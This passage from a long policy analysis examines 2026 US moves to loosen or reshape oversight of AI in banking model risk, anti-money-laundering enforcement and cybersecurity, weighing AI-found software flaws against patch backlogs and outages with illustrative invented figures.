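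FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* gives a fuller list of the institute's requests, which can be set beside the results:

| What the institute asked for | What the agencies did |
|---|---|
| Take low-risk and advisory AI tools out of automatic coverage | Took out all generative and agentic AI, whatever its risk |
| Use adaptive controls for generative and agentic AI | Left the controls to each bank and promised to ask for comments |
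| Spare lower-risk models from burdensome independent validation | Let banks match validation to a model's importance, and only track the models they consider immaterial |
| Supervise real-world outcomes instead of procedural checklists | Ruled out criticism for non-compliance with the guidance |

The banks got a broader exclusion for generative and agentic AI than the one in the first row. The agencies based it on the type of technology, so the guidance doesn't cover an assistant that drafts emails or an agent that approves loans. It still covers a conventional fraud detector, even though fraud detection was the institute's main example of AI that banks needed quickly.

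The agencies did not adopt the institute's reasoning either. They justified the overall revision by citing supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. They excluded generative AI because it is new and changing fast, not because they had found that it lowers risk. Its novelty could also be a reason to supervise it more closely.

### Bowman on defense and attack

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve explained the exclusion ten days later in a speech at a government roundtable on AI and cybersecurity, published as *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies might need a different approach. She expected banks' other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

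Bowman gave both sides, using the example of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that finds weaknesses in software. A bank can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses, but an attacker could use it to find and exploit them. The Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve's chair had already called in the largest banks to discuss it. Bowman described the risks of AI as clear and its potential benefits for cybersecurity as tremendous, and asked how regulators should weigh them. She did not claim to know the answer, which makes her a more cautious advocate than the institute.

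Bowman also said that the Federal Reserve was giving priority to problems that lead to a bank's failure. This is a sensible use of examiners' time, but it would miss some of the harm that AI can do. If a fraud detector wrongly froze the accounts of 10,000 customers, the bank would probably survive, but the customers might be unable to pay their rent.

### Critics and the duties that remain

The institute had once called for the repeal of SR 11-7. Senior model-risk executives at US banks disagreed and wanted consistent supervision and auditing of models, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. These executives have an interest in keeping the guidance, since it gives their departments authority within the bank. But they also know better than most people what the reviews find, and their opposition shows that opinion within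 the banks was divided.

After April, the main criticism was that the regulators had removed one framework without providing another. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the regulators excluded generative AI just as banks were building AI into lending, trading and risk management, and set no date for the promised request for comments. The critic in American Banker adds that a bank may find it hard to pass the losses on to anyone else. Insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and AI suppliers typically cap their liability at twelve months of fees.

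Defenders of the exclusion reply that banks still have to manage these risks. The agencies reserved the right to act against any violation of law, or any "unsafe or unsound practices", that results from poor management of model risk. They also told banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for tools outside the guidance. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes this point to bankers, and Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) expects banks that focus their governance on their most important models to deploy AI faster than competitors that treat model risk mainly as compliance.

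The reply is correct about the law, and it rules out the claim that generative AI in banks is now unregulated. But a general duty is weaker than specific guidance. SR 11-7 set out what a bank should check before a launch, whereas a regulator has to apply the "unsafe or unsound" standard to the facts of each case, often after something has gone wrong. Regulators have also made that standard harder to use. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticizing banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

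### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of failure

Nine months is a long time to leave a good fraud detector unused, but that figure is a maximum, and the average delay could be much shorter. The figure comes from the banks' own trade group. As PYMNTS and FindKnowDo describe the letter, the institute does not estimate how much fraud the delays allowed or how many faulty tools the reviews stopped. The OCC gave neither estimate when it announced the new guidance.

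Both numbers matter, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an AI tool would prevent $2 million of fraud a month, so a nine-month review costs $18 million. If the tool has a serious fault, launching it without a review would cost $100 million. The review pays for itself if the chance that it catches such a fault is more than 18 percent:

chance of catching a serious fault × loss from the fault > months of delay × fraud prevented per month

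If the bank would have spent three months testing the tool even without the guidance, only the other six months of delay are due to the guidance. The cost of the delay then falls to $12 million and the break-even chance to 12 percent. If the bank could run the tool on half of its payments during those six months, the delay would cost $6 million, and a fault would do less damage while the reviewers looked for it.

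With a break-even chance of 12 percent, reviews would be worthwhile if they caught a serious fault in one tool out of five, but not in one out of fifty. The length of the delay alone isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Not knowing the rate also weakens the case for the reviews, since their defenders need to show how often they catch serious faults.

Banks could supply much of the missing evidence. A bank should know when each tool entered review, what faults the reviewers found and how much fraud the bank suffered in the meantime. It could estimate how much of that fraud the tool would have prevented by running the tool in the background during the review and recording which payments it would have blocked. With enough of these records, the regulators could make a four-way comparison of losses, treating the review as the rule.

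Even if the records showed that reviews of fraud detectors cost more than they saved, this would justify a faster procedure only for fraud detectors, because delaying AI that approves loans or advises customers by a few months does not help criminals.

Defensive AI can also create new risks. An agent that can freeze accounts or change a bank's security settings is useful against attackers, but it is also a tempting target, because anyone who gained control of it could use those same powers. The more freedom the bank gives the agent to act quickly, the more damage it could do.

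### What has happened since

Despite the exclusion, supervisors have kept asking banks about AI. By June 2026, examiners were raising it in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

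State officials have gone further. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79 percent of US banks had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for them to use in examining AI. A week later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described an appeal by attorneys general for Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

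On November 4 the OCC partly filled the gap by giving its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI (OCC, 2026). It noted that the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI. The framework bases the level of risk more on what could happen if the AI fails and how freely it can act than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach is better than that of SR 26-2, which excludes both generative and agentic AI.

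The OCC's framework has less force than SR 11-7 had. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The OCC did suggest that some principles of model risk management can guide the use of generative AI, with the frequency and independence of checks adapted to systems that change often or give varying answers. That suggestion weakens the argument that the technology is too different for the old principles to apply, though it supports the institute's request for adaptive controls.

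In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December. Nothing in SR 26-2 would automatically bring generative AI back under the guidance, whatever the number of failures or the size of the losses. The agencies could revise the guidance again to include it, and Congress could require them to.

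The three agencies have moved faster on guidance about banks' suppliers, which matters because many banks buy their AI instead of building it. On September 11 they and the regulator of credit unions proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers. They want to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches", according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities.

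The Bank Policy Institute had asked regulators to confirm that banks need to oversee only their direct suppliers, not the suppliers' subcontractors. If a bank buys a chatbot from a software company that runs it on another developer's AI model, that developer is a subcontractor. Under the institute's approach, the bank would not have to oversee the developer, even though the developer's model writes the chatbot's answers. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the deadline for comments on their proposal to December 16.

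## Lighter enforcement for banks that use AI against money laundering

Banks also use models to look for money laundering, in which criminals disguise money from crime as legitimate income. In April 2026 the Treasury proposed to limit when regulators can act against a bank for weaknesses in this work, and to count effective use of AI in the bank's favor. Most of the relief would not depend on whether a bank uses AI.

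### What banks must do, and the problem of false alerts

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require a bank to have an anti-money-laundering program with internal controls, an officer in charge, staff training and independent testing. The bank must also know its customers' business well enough to notice unusual activity, and must report suspicious transactions and cash transactions above $10,000.

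Traditional monitoring software applies fixed rules, such as flagging any customer who makes several cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week. An analyst then checks each alert. A restaurant owner depositing the weekend's takings can set off the same alert as a drug dealer. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research on compliance technology, found that a large percentage of the alerts from such systems are false and create a huge workload.

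The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026) estimates that the average bank or credit union spends about $600,000 a year on its anti-money-laundering program. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames supervisors for part of the burden and has criticized their "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

### FinCEN's proposal

FinCEN administers the Bank Secrecy Act. Its proposal of April 7 would make these changes:

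- A program would count as effective if the bank designed it reasonably for its own risks and carried it out "in all material respects".
- Once a bank had properly set up its program, regulators could take significant action under the program rule only over a significant or systemic failure to carry it out.
- Examiners would check that a bank's decisions followed from a sensible assessment of its risks, but would not replace the bank's judgment with their own. FinCEN wants no "regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions.
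- Bank regulators using powers delegated by FinCEN would normally have to give its director 30 days' notice of a significant action and consider the director's views.

In FinCEN's announcement, Bessent complained that Washington had judged banks by their paperwork instead of their ability to stop illicit finance. But the new definition of "effective" is based on whether a bank's program is well designed and whether the bank follows it, not on how much laundering the bank stops. The test does cover more than paperwork, since a bank would fail if it learned that a new type of customer was high-risk but kept treating it as low-risk. Still, a bank could pass while missing most of the laundering that went through its accounts.

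FinCEN justifies the proposal mainly on grounds other than AI. It cites a 2020 law that tells banks to concentrate on riskier customers, the president's order on deregulation, and the worry that banks close legitimate customers' accounts to avoid trouble. It also argues that banks know their own risks better than regulators do. Greenspan made a similar argument about banks' internal models, with a similar weakness. A bank may know which customers are suspicious but have little reason to act without the fear of enforcement, because it earns fees from them and other people suffer from the crimes.

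### What AI would count for

Before taking or reviewing an enforcement action, the director "shall consider" how far the bank has advanced the government's priorities against illicit finance. A bank can do this by giving useful information to law enforcement, by analyzing its data proactively, or through what FinCEN calls "innovative activities producing demonstrable outputs" that show its program is effective. The text gives "effective use of artificial intelligence" as an example.

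This wording makes AI a factor for the director to consider, not a safe harbor that would guarantee no penalty for a bank that met certain conditions. The director would also weigh the bank's size, its risk profile and anything else the director thought appropriate, and could still act against a bank with excellent AI. The bank would need to show outputs from its AI, so buying the software would not be enough. The accounting firm BDO sees a similar bargain in the higher threshold for enforcement, which it describes as relief for sound programs with a heightened expectation that they work in practice.

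The proposal leaves open what would qualify as a demonstrable output, and FinCEN asked the public how the director might judge such activities. The answer matters because a bank can easily show that it has reduced false alerts, but it is harder to show that it has caught more laundering.

FinCEN also promises that a bank experimenting responsibly with new technology will not face extra enforcement risk solely for using it. The promise covers the bank's choice of tool but not its results, and it is reasonable, because a bank that tries out AI may discover laundering that its old system missed, and it might prefer not to look if the discovery could be used against it. FinCEN also shares banks' concern that guidance on model risk may be too burdensome and a poor fit for anti-money-laundering work, and the bank regulators withdrew their 2021 statement on money-laundering models later that month.

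House Republicans French Hill, who chairs the Financial Services Committee, and Warren Davidson urged FinCEN to go further and let banks use AI throughout their programs, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). They argue that banks must be able to respond as launderers adopt new tools.

The headline refers to a request for a final rule. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) still treated the rule as a proposal in late October, and FinCEN does not appear to have made it final by early December. The rule would take effect a year after FinCEN issued the final version. Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026) explains that three other regulators proposed matching changes in April. The Federal Reserve followed in July. Enforcement has continued in the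 meantime, and in August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest such penalty against a securities broker-dealer. The proposed limits on enforcement cover only banks, so they would not have helped that firm.

### Fewer alerts and more laundering

An example with invented figures shows how an AI system can look much better than the system it replaces and still let more laundering through. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit:

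| | Old system | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Illicit transactions caught | 400 | 380 |
| Precision (share of alerts that are illicit) | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Illicit transactions missed | 600 | 620 |
| Recall (share of illicit transactions caught) | 40% | 38% |

Alerts fall by 60 percent and precision more than doubles, but 20 more illicit transactions get through. The bank can fill in only the first three rows, because nobody tells it about the laundering it missed. It might notice that it caught 380 illicit transactions this year, down from 400 last year, but that could also mean that its customers laundered less.

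The bank may still be right to switch. If an analyst's check costs $30, the AI saves $900,000, or $45,000 for each extra transaction missed. Some of those transactions will do less than $45,000 of harm, though a payment that finances a terrorist attack could do far more. Analysts with fewer alerts to check may also check them more carefully. If tired analysts recognized only 280 of the 400 illicit transactions the old system flagged, and less tired analysts recognized 304 of the 380 the AI flagged, the bank would report more laundering with the AI.

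A better use of the AI would be to lower its threshold until it raised 50,000 alerts, as the old system did. It might then catch 500 illicit transactions, more than the old system caught for the same amount of work. The same software can therefore save money or catch more criminals, depending on where the bank sets the threshold. If the director accepts a fall in alerts as a demonstrable output, banks will have a reason to choose the savings.

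### What the published studies measure

*Tracking financial crime through code and law*, a review of compliance technology, describes a machine-learning model that Jullum and colleagues (2020) tested at DNB, a Norwegian bank. It reports that the model reduced manual reviews by 51 percent and detected 80 percent of suspicious cases. This is more useful than a vendor's figure, but the 80 percent can only refer to cases that somebody had already identified as suspicious. If the old system had found all of those cases, the model missed a fifth of them. The review also cites Al-Ababneh and colleagues (2024), who report 30 percent fewer false positives and a 25 percent improvement in detecting high-risk activity.

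Researchers often use synthetic data, in which they know every illicit transaction because they created the data themselves. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) is a small parallel to the example above. On its synthetic test data, the best single model raised 72 alerts and caught 64 illicit transactions. Combining that model with others reduced the alerts to 65, but the combination caught only 59 illicit transactions. The paper describes this as a reduction in alerts without any gain in recall, and warns that its numbers would not carry over to real platforms.

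The single model's precision was high, at 89 percent, but its precision averaged over all levels of recall was 0.047, where a perfect detector scores 1. This implies that the 64 illicit transactions it caught were only around one in twenty of those in the test.

*GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) is more encouraging. It tests a method for spotting smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into many small transfers. The tests used synthetic networks of accounts with planted laundering patterns. About 70 percent of alerts from the best versions of the method were correct, while more than half of the alerts from two older methods were false. Performance was worse on a pattern that used "existing mules".

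Such tests show that AI can find patterns that researchers know how to imitate, but real launderers change their methods to avoid detection. *TRACK* (2026), another paper on detecting laundering accounts, cautions that synthetic labels may not reflect the noise and reporting delays of real systems, and calls for each institution to do its own validation of the model. It also points out that a false alert can lead to restrictions on an innocent customer's account, so reducing false alerts protects customers as well as saving analysts' time.

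### Measuring the laundering that nobody saw

In *AMLGENTEX*, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) explain that real data on money laundering are poor because launderers hide on purpose, confirmed cases are rare, and each bank sees only its own part of the network through which money moves. The team, from the research center AI Sweden and two Swedish banks, built a simulator to test detectors under these conditions.

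A regulator could use a simulator like this to plant test cases in a bank's monitoring system and count how many the system flags. The regulator would know the right answer for each case, and could keep the cases secret so that the bank cannot tune its software to them. But the cases would test only for laundering methods that the regulator had thought of.

When a court convicts a launderer, the bank can check whether its system flagged the transactions at the time. This tests the system on real cases, but convictions can take years, and the comparison favors the old system if its alerts led the police to the launderer.

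A bank can also have analysts examine a random sample of transactions that the system did not flag. In the example, the AI leaves 980,000 transactions unflagged, of which 620 are illicit. A sample of 10,000 would contain about six illicit transactions on average, but it could easily contain two or twelve by chance. The bank's estimate of how many it missed could therefore be anywhere from about 200 to about 1,200. That is precise enough to expose a disastrous system, but not to detect a difference of 20. The method also assumes that analysts can recognize laundering in the transactions they review.

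Running both systems on the same transactions gives a better comparison. Suppose both catch the same 300 illicit transactions, the old system alone catches another 100, and the AI alone catches another 80. Analysts who check all the alerts will find that the AI catches 20 fewer, even without knowing how many illicit transactions both systems missed. The bank has to keep paying for the old system's alerts during the trial, but it could reduce the cost by checking a random sample of them.

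The comparison ends when the bank switches off the old system. Launderers may then return to methods that the old rules would have caught, so a good result in the trial might not last. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success increasingly depends on recognizing when not to trust the machine's output. That is difficult for analysts who see only the transactions the system flags.

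### Did the old rules work?

Supporters can reply, with good reason, that nobody showed the old rules worked either. FinCEN notes that the existing rules set no standards for a program's effectiveness. A critic who demands proof that AI catches at least as much laundering as the old methods did is comparing it with a baseline that nobody has measured.

There is some evidence that banks' reports are useful. FinCEN cites a Government Accountability Office survey, which estimated that 72 percent of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies who worked on investigations from 2015 to 2018 had used the reports. But this is a proxy measure, and it does not show how much laundering the reports prevented or whether the police would have missed anything if banks had raised half as many alerts.

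The reply justifies experiments with new systems and weakens the case for punishing a bank over a missing document. It does not justify lighter enforcement on the grounds that AI has reduced laundering, because showing that would require the same missing measurements. FinCEN itself asked for any data that could help quantify how much laundering its proposal would prevent. It expects total compliance spending to stay about the same, with banks moving effort from safer customers to riskier ones, which could catch more criminals for the same money. But the proposal sets no minimum budget, so banks could also keep some of the savings, although regulators could still act if a bank's resources became so inadequate that its program failed.

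Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that three international bodies, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, concluded in December that the United States was falling short. This finding supports the complaint about the current system, but not the idea that lighter enforcement would fix it.

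FinCEN could reverse the change through another rulemaking, but its enforcement provisions include no condition that would reverse it automatically. Such a condition would be hard to write without a measure of how much laundering banks miss. FinCEN could begin to address this gap in the final rule by defining "demonstrable outputs" to include results from planted cases and side-by-side trials, and by giving banks no credit for a fall in alerts alone.

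## AI that finds software flaws and the case for lighter cybersecurity rules

Software companies can count the flaws that AI finds in their code, whereas banks cannot count the laundering they miss. In 2026 those counts rose so quickly that some developers concluded defenders could finally get ahead of attackers. This claim could support lighter cybersecurity rules, and the US government loosened some of these rules in 2025 and 2026. But it gave other reasons, and when it cited AI's effect on attacks, it mostly demanded that flaws be fixed faster.

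### Why some developers expect defenders to win

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to steal data or take control of a computer. Developers fix it by releasing a patch, a code change that users then have to install. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month.

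The most optimistic account came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla said it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found, compared with 22 that an earlier Claude model had helped it fix two Firefox versions before.

Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because a defender must protect all of the code, while an attacker needs only one way in. An attacker could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that the defenders' automated tools had missed. If AI makes every such flaw easy to find, defenders can find it first. Mozilla also argues that the number of flaws is finite, and says it has seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found.

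Mozilla's evidence is better than most because its engineers fixed the flaws as well as finding them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that they fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. They rated 180 of the 271 bugs found with Mythos as high severity, but note that one such bug is usually not enough to take over the browser because Firefox has several layers of defense. The number of bugs fixed is therefore only a proxy for the reduction in successful attacks.

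The count also does not show how many flaws are left. Searching twice can help estimate this. If one search finds 200 flaws and a second, independent search finds 150, of which 120 are the same, the code probably contains about 200 × 150 / 120 = 250 flaws. If only 30 are the same, it probably contains about 1,000. But two AI models may miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Mozilla says it has not yet found all of Firefox's bugs. It also concedes that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as AI can find them.

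US officials have made more modest claims. In a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president said that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also raises new national security considerations. Bowman had likewise said that Mythos could help either side.

### Why finding a flaw is not enough

Finding a flaw makes users safer only if the developer repairs it and users install the repair before an attacker exploits the flaw. In an invented example, a developer finds 100 flaws a month and repairs all of them. With AI, it finds 300 a month and repairs 150. It now repairs 50% more flaws, but it also leaves 150 known flaws unrepaired each month, which add up to 1,800 after a year.

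This does not necessarily mean the software is more dangerous. The flaws existed before anyone found them, and the developer now removes 150 a month instead of 100. If the software started with 10,000 flaws and gained no new ones, 8,200 would remain after a year with the AI and 8,800 without it. Mozilla's optimism makes sense on this view.

The danger depends on how many of the remaining flaws attackers know about. If they know 1 percent of the 8,800, they have 88. If they also get AI and can find 3 percent of the 8,200, they have 246, even though the code has fewer flaws. So defenders benefit most while they have better AI than attackers, but Anthropic warned in May that many other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos.

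The developer's choice of which flaws to repair also matters. If 30 of the 300 flaws found each month are dangerous, a developer who can repair 150 a month and starts with the worst will fix all 30 and leave 150 minor flaws. Choosing at random would leave about 15 dangerous flaws each month, or 180 after a year. When AI finds more flaws than developers can repair, a rule about which to fix first becomes more useful than it was before.

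### How quickly developers repair flaws

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found that maintainers could not keep up. Several told the company they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

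Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of these reports. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserved the figures for May, which allows a comparison with November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

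Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled. These figures cover only the flaws Anthropic has reported. Its models have flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the company says human review is delaying the rest.

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may be false alarms, because at maintainers' request Anthropic sends many reports without an outside check. But false alarms probably explain only a small part of the backlog, since outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of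 the findings they had reviewed by November. Maintainers may also have decided that some flaws were not worth fixing, or fixed them without announcing it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but was suspicious of the data. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which helps to prove what it found and when, but outsiders can check that the details are unchanged only after Anthropic releases them.

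Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and says they were this fast because they did not have to go through volunteers. Supporters and opponents of lighter rules therefore both have evidence. AI has helped well-staffed companies such as Mozilla remove flaws much faster, but many open-source projects have built up backlogs of known, unfixed flaws.

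Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in promoting Mythos, expects software to become far safer in the end but accepts that this "interim period" carries new risks. The Bank Policy Institute, which argued in 2025 that banks needed defensive AI quickly, also said in June 2026 that defenders' work is harder in the short term. Someone who shares these expectations could oppose lighter rules now and still support them eventually.

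### How quickly users install repairs

Anthropic's count ends when the developer releases a patch, and the company notes that many users may not have installed it by then. Researchers customarily wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to update.

Attackers may not wait that long. Synack's *FedRAMP forges ahead with faster vulnerability remediation* cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023. A company that took 30 days to install a patch would have finished well before the typical attack in 2018 but 25 days after it in 2023. Synack sells security testing, so it benefits from customers' alarm, but the figures are Mandiant's. They predate Mythos, so they can't show how such models have affected that time.

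Installing patches faster carries its own risk, which became a public issue in November 2026. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on November 11, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency also had problems that month. The aviation agency's communications failure grounded planes for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes the administration's statement that there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals caused them. The article describes an indirect connection to AI, in that organizations are racing to patch the flaws AI finds, and hurried patches can cause glitches.

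Some experts call emergency patching a major cause of some recent tech outages, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times the figure for the previous year. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching sometimes causes "short-term disruption".

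More patches could cause more outages even if each patch were as reliable as before. Suppose one fix in 1,000 breaks something important. At 60 fixes a month, this would happen about once every 17 months, but at 1,200, more than once a month. This does not prove that patching caused any particular outage in November. But a regulator that counted only prevented attacks would overlook outages caused by patches, and a very short deadline for every patch could cause more of them by leaving less time for testing.

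### What officials gave as reasons for lighter rules

Three US policies might seem to rest on the claim that AI lowers cybersecurity risk. One is the White House's national cyber strategy, *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026). It promises to streamline cybersecurity rules, on the grounds that defense should not be "a costly checklist" and that companies need agility to keep pace with changing threats. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) calls this one of the clearest departures from the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which called for more cybersecurity and privacy laws. The new strategy also drops a proposal to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

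The White House does not mention AI in the part of the strategy about regulation. Elsewhere it promises to defend federal networks with AI, including AI agents, but it does not offer this as a reason for lighter rules. If the "rapidly evolving threats" in its argument include attacks that use AI, the White House is assuming that AI raises the risk. The strategy is a statement of intent, and agencies or Congress would have to change the rules.

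The second policy did change a rule. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew two memos, from 2022 and 2023, that had required federal agencies to obtain attestations from the producers of software they used. An attestation is a formal statement that the producer followed certain secure development practices. If a producer could not provide one, the agency had to request an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies may still ask for attestations, but they no longer have to.

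OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) criticizes the old attestation process on two main grounds. It calls the process "unproven and burdensome", with too much attention to compliance, and faults it for ignoring insecure hardware. The memo does not mention AI, and OMB issued it about three months before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. OMB gave no figures for the cost of attestation or the number of breaches it had prevented.

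Not everyone in the software industry accepted this reasoning. Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his organization had not found attestation especially burdensome. He said its main concern was that the requirement covered only some of the recommended practices, and that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the full set. In *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden administration official told CyberScoop that the withdrawal was the "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity they had seen from the Trump administration. OMB's best reply is that a form that companies with good security can easily complete may do little to improve companies with bad security. OMB could restore the requirement with another memo, but it set no conditions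 for doing so.

The third policy, FedRAMP 20x, comes closest to having software do what a rule was meant to do. FedRAMP is the federal program that vets cloud services before agencies use them. It traditionally required providers to describe in writing how they met each of a long list of security controls. Under 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, providers instead report on "Key Security Indicators", many of which software can check from the service's settings. For example, a program can test every hour whether each account requires a second proof of identity at login, whereas a written description may be out of date soon after an assessor reads it.

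FedRAMP (2025) justifies the change by saying that continuous automated checks can do most of the assessment for simple cloud services. It also cites a law that requires the government to automate security reviews. The document does not mention AI, and a program can read a setting without it. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by a participant in the pilot, also criticizes the older process as manual and too slow for modern cloud services.

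Whether 20x counts as relaxing a rule is debatable. Providers write less, but they must still patch flaws, scan for new ones, train their staff and report incidents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says automated checks had to cover at least 70 percent of the indicators in the second phase of the pilot. People are still useful for the rest, because software can confirm that a provider keeps security logs but can less easily confirm that anyone understands them. FedRAMP's standard does not compare how many weaknesses each method catches, which would be the natural test of whether they provide an equivalent level of safety.

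So the argument that AI lowers risk is missing from the official case for all three policies. A supporter could still base a good argument on the shortage of people who repair flaws. If AI finds more flaws than engineers can fix, every hour they spend on paperwork does more harm than it used to. In the earlier example, suppose the engineers who repair 150 flaws a month spend a tenth of their time on compliance documents. Without that work they could repair about 167, and the stock of unrepaired flaws would grow by 133 a month instead of 150. The gain is real but small, and the kind of automated evidence FedRAMP wants could achieve much of it without dropping the check.

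### AI as a reason for shorter deadlines

On June 10, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive on how quickly civilian federal agencies must repair vulnerabilities. CISA (2026) cited AI as a reason for the rules, warning that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and an attack.

The directive sorts flaws by four questions, set out in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026):

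- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the system?

Agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether an attacker has already got in, according to the security company Tenable. They can defer work on lower-risk flaws, which gives them more time to test those patches. The deferral relaxes a rule, and AI is one of the reasons. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA pointed to AI's effect on the number of flaws. But CISA's reasoning is that AI has created more work than agencies can do at once, not that it has made their systems safer.

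FedRAMP responded six days later by tightening its own rules. FedRAMP (2026) told cloud providers that the monthly scans most of them relied on were "insufficient". It moved the deadline for adopting its new vulnerability rules from June 2027 to December 7, 2026. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, providers must now assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw. Those that miss the deadline can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

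The June executive order contains both tendencies. The president refuses to burden AI developers with heavy regulation and says the order's section on advanced models cannot be used to create a mandatory license for them. He also orders CISA to issue binding directives on defending federal systems, and tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Somebody would still have to write the patches, but the clearinghouse could keep maintainers from receiving the same report from several companies.

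### Which duties AI could replace

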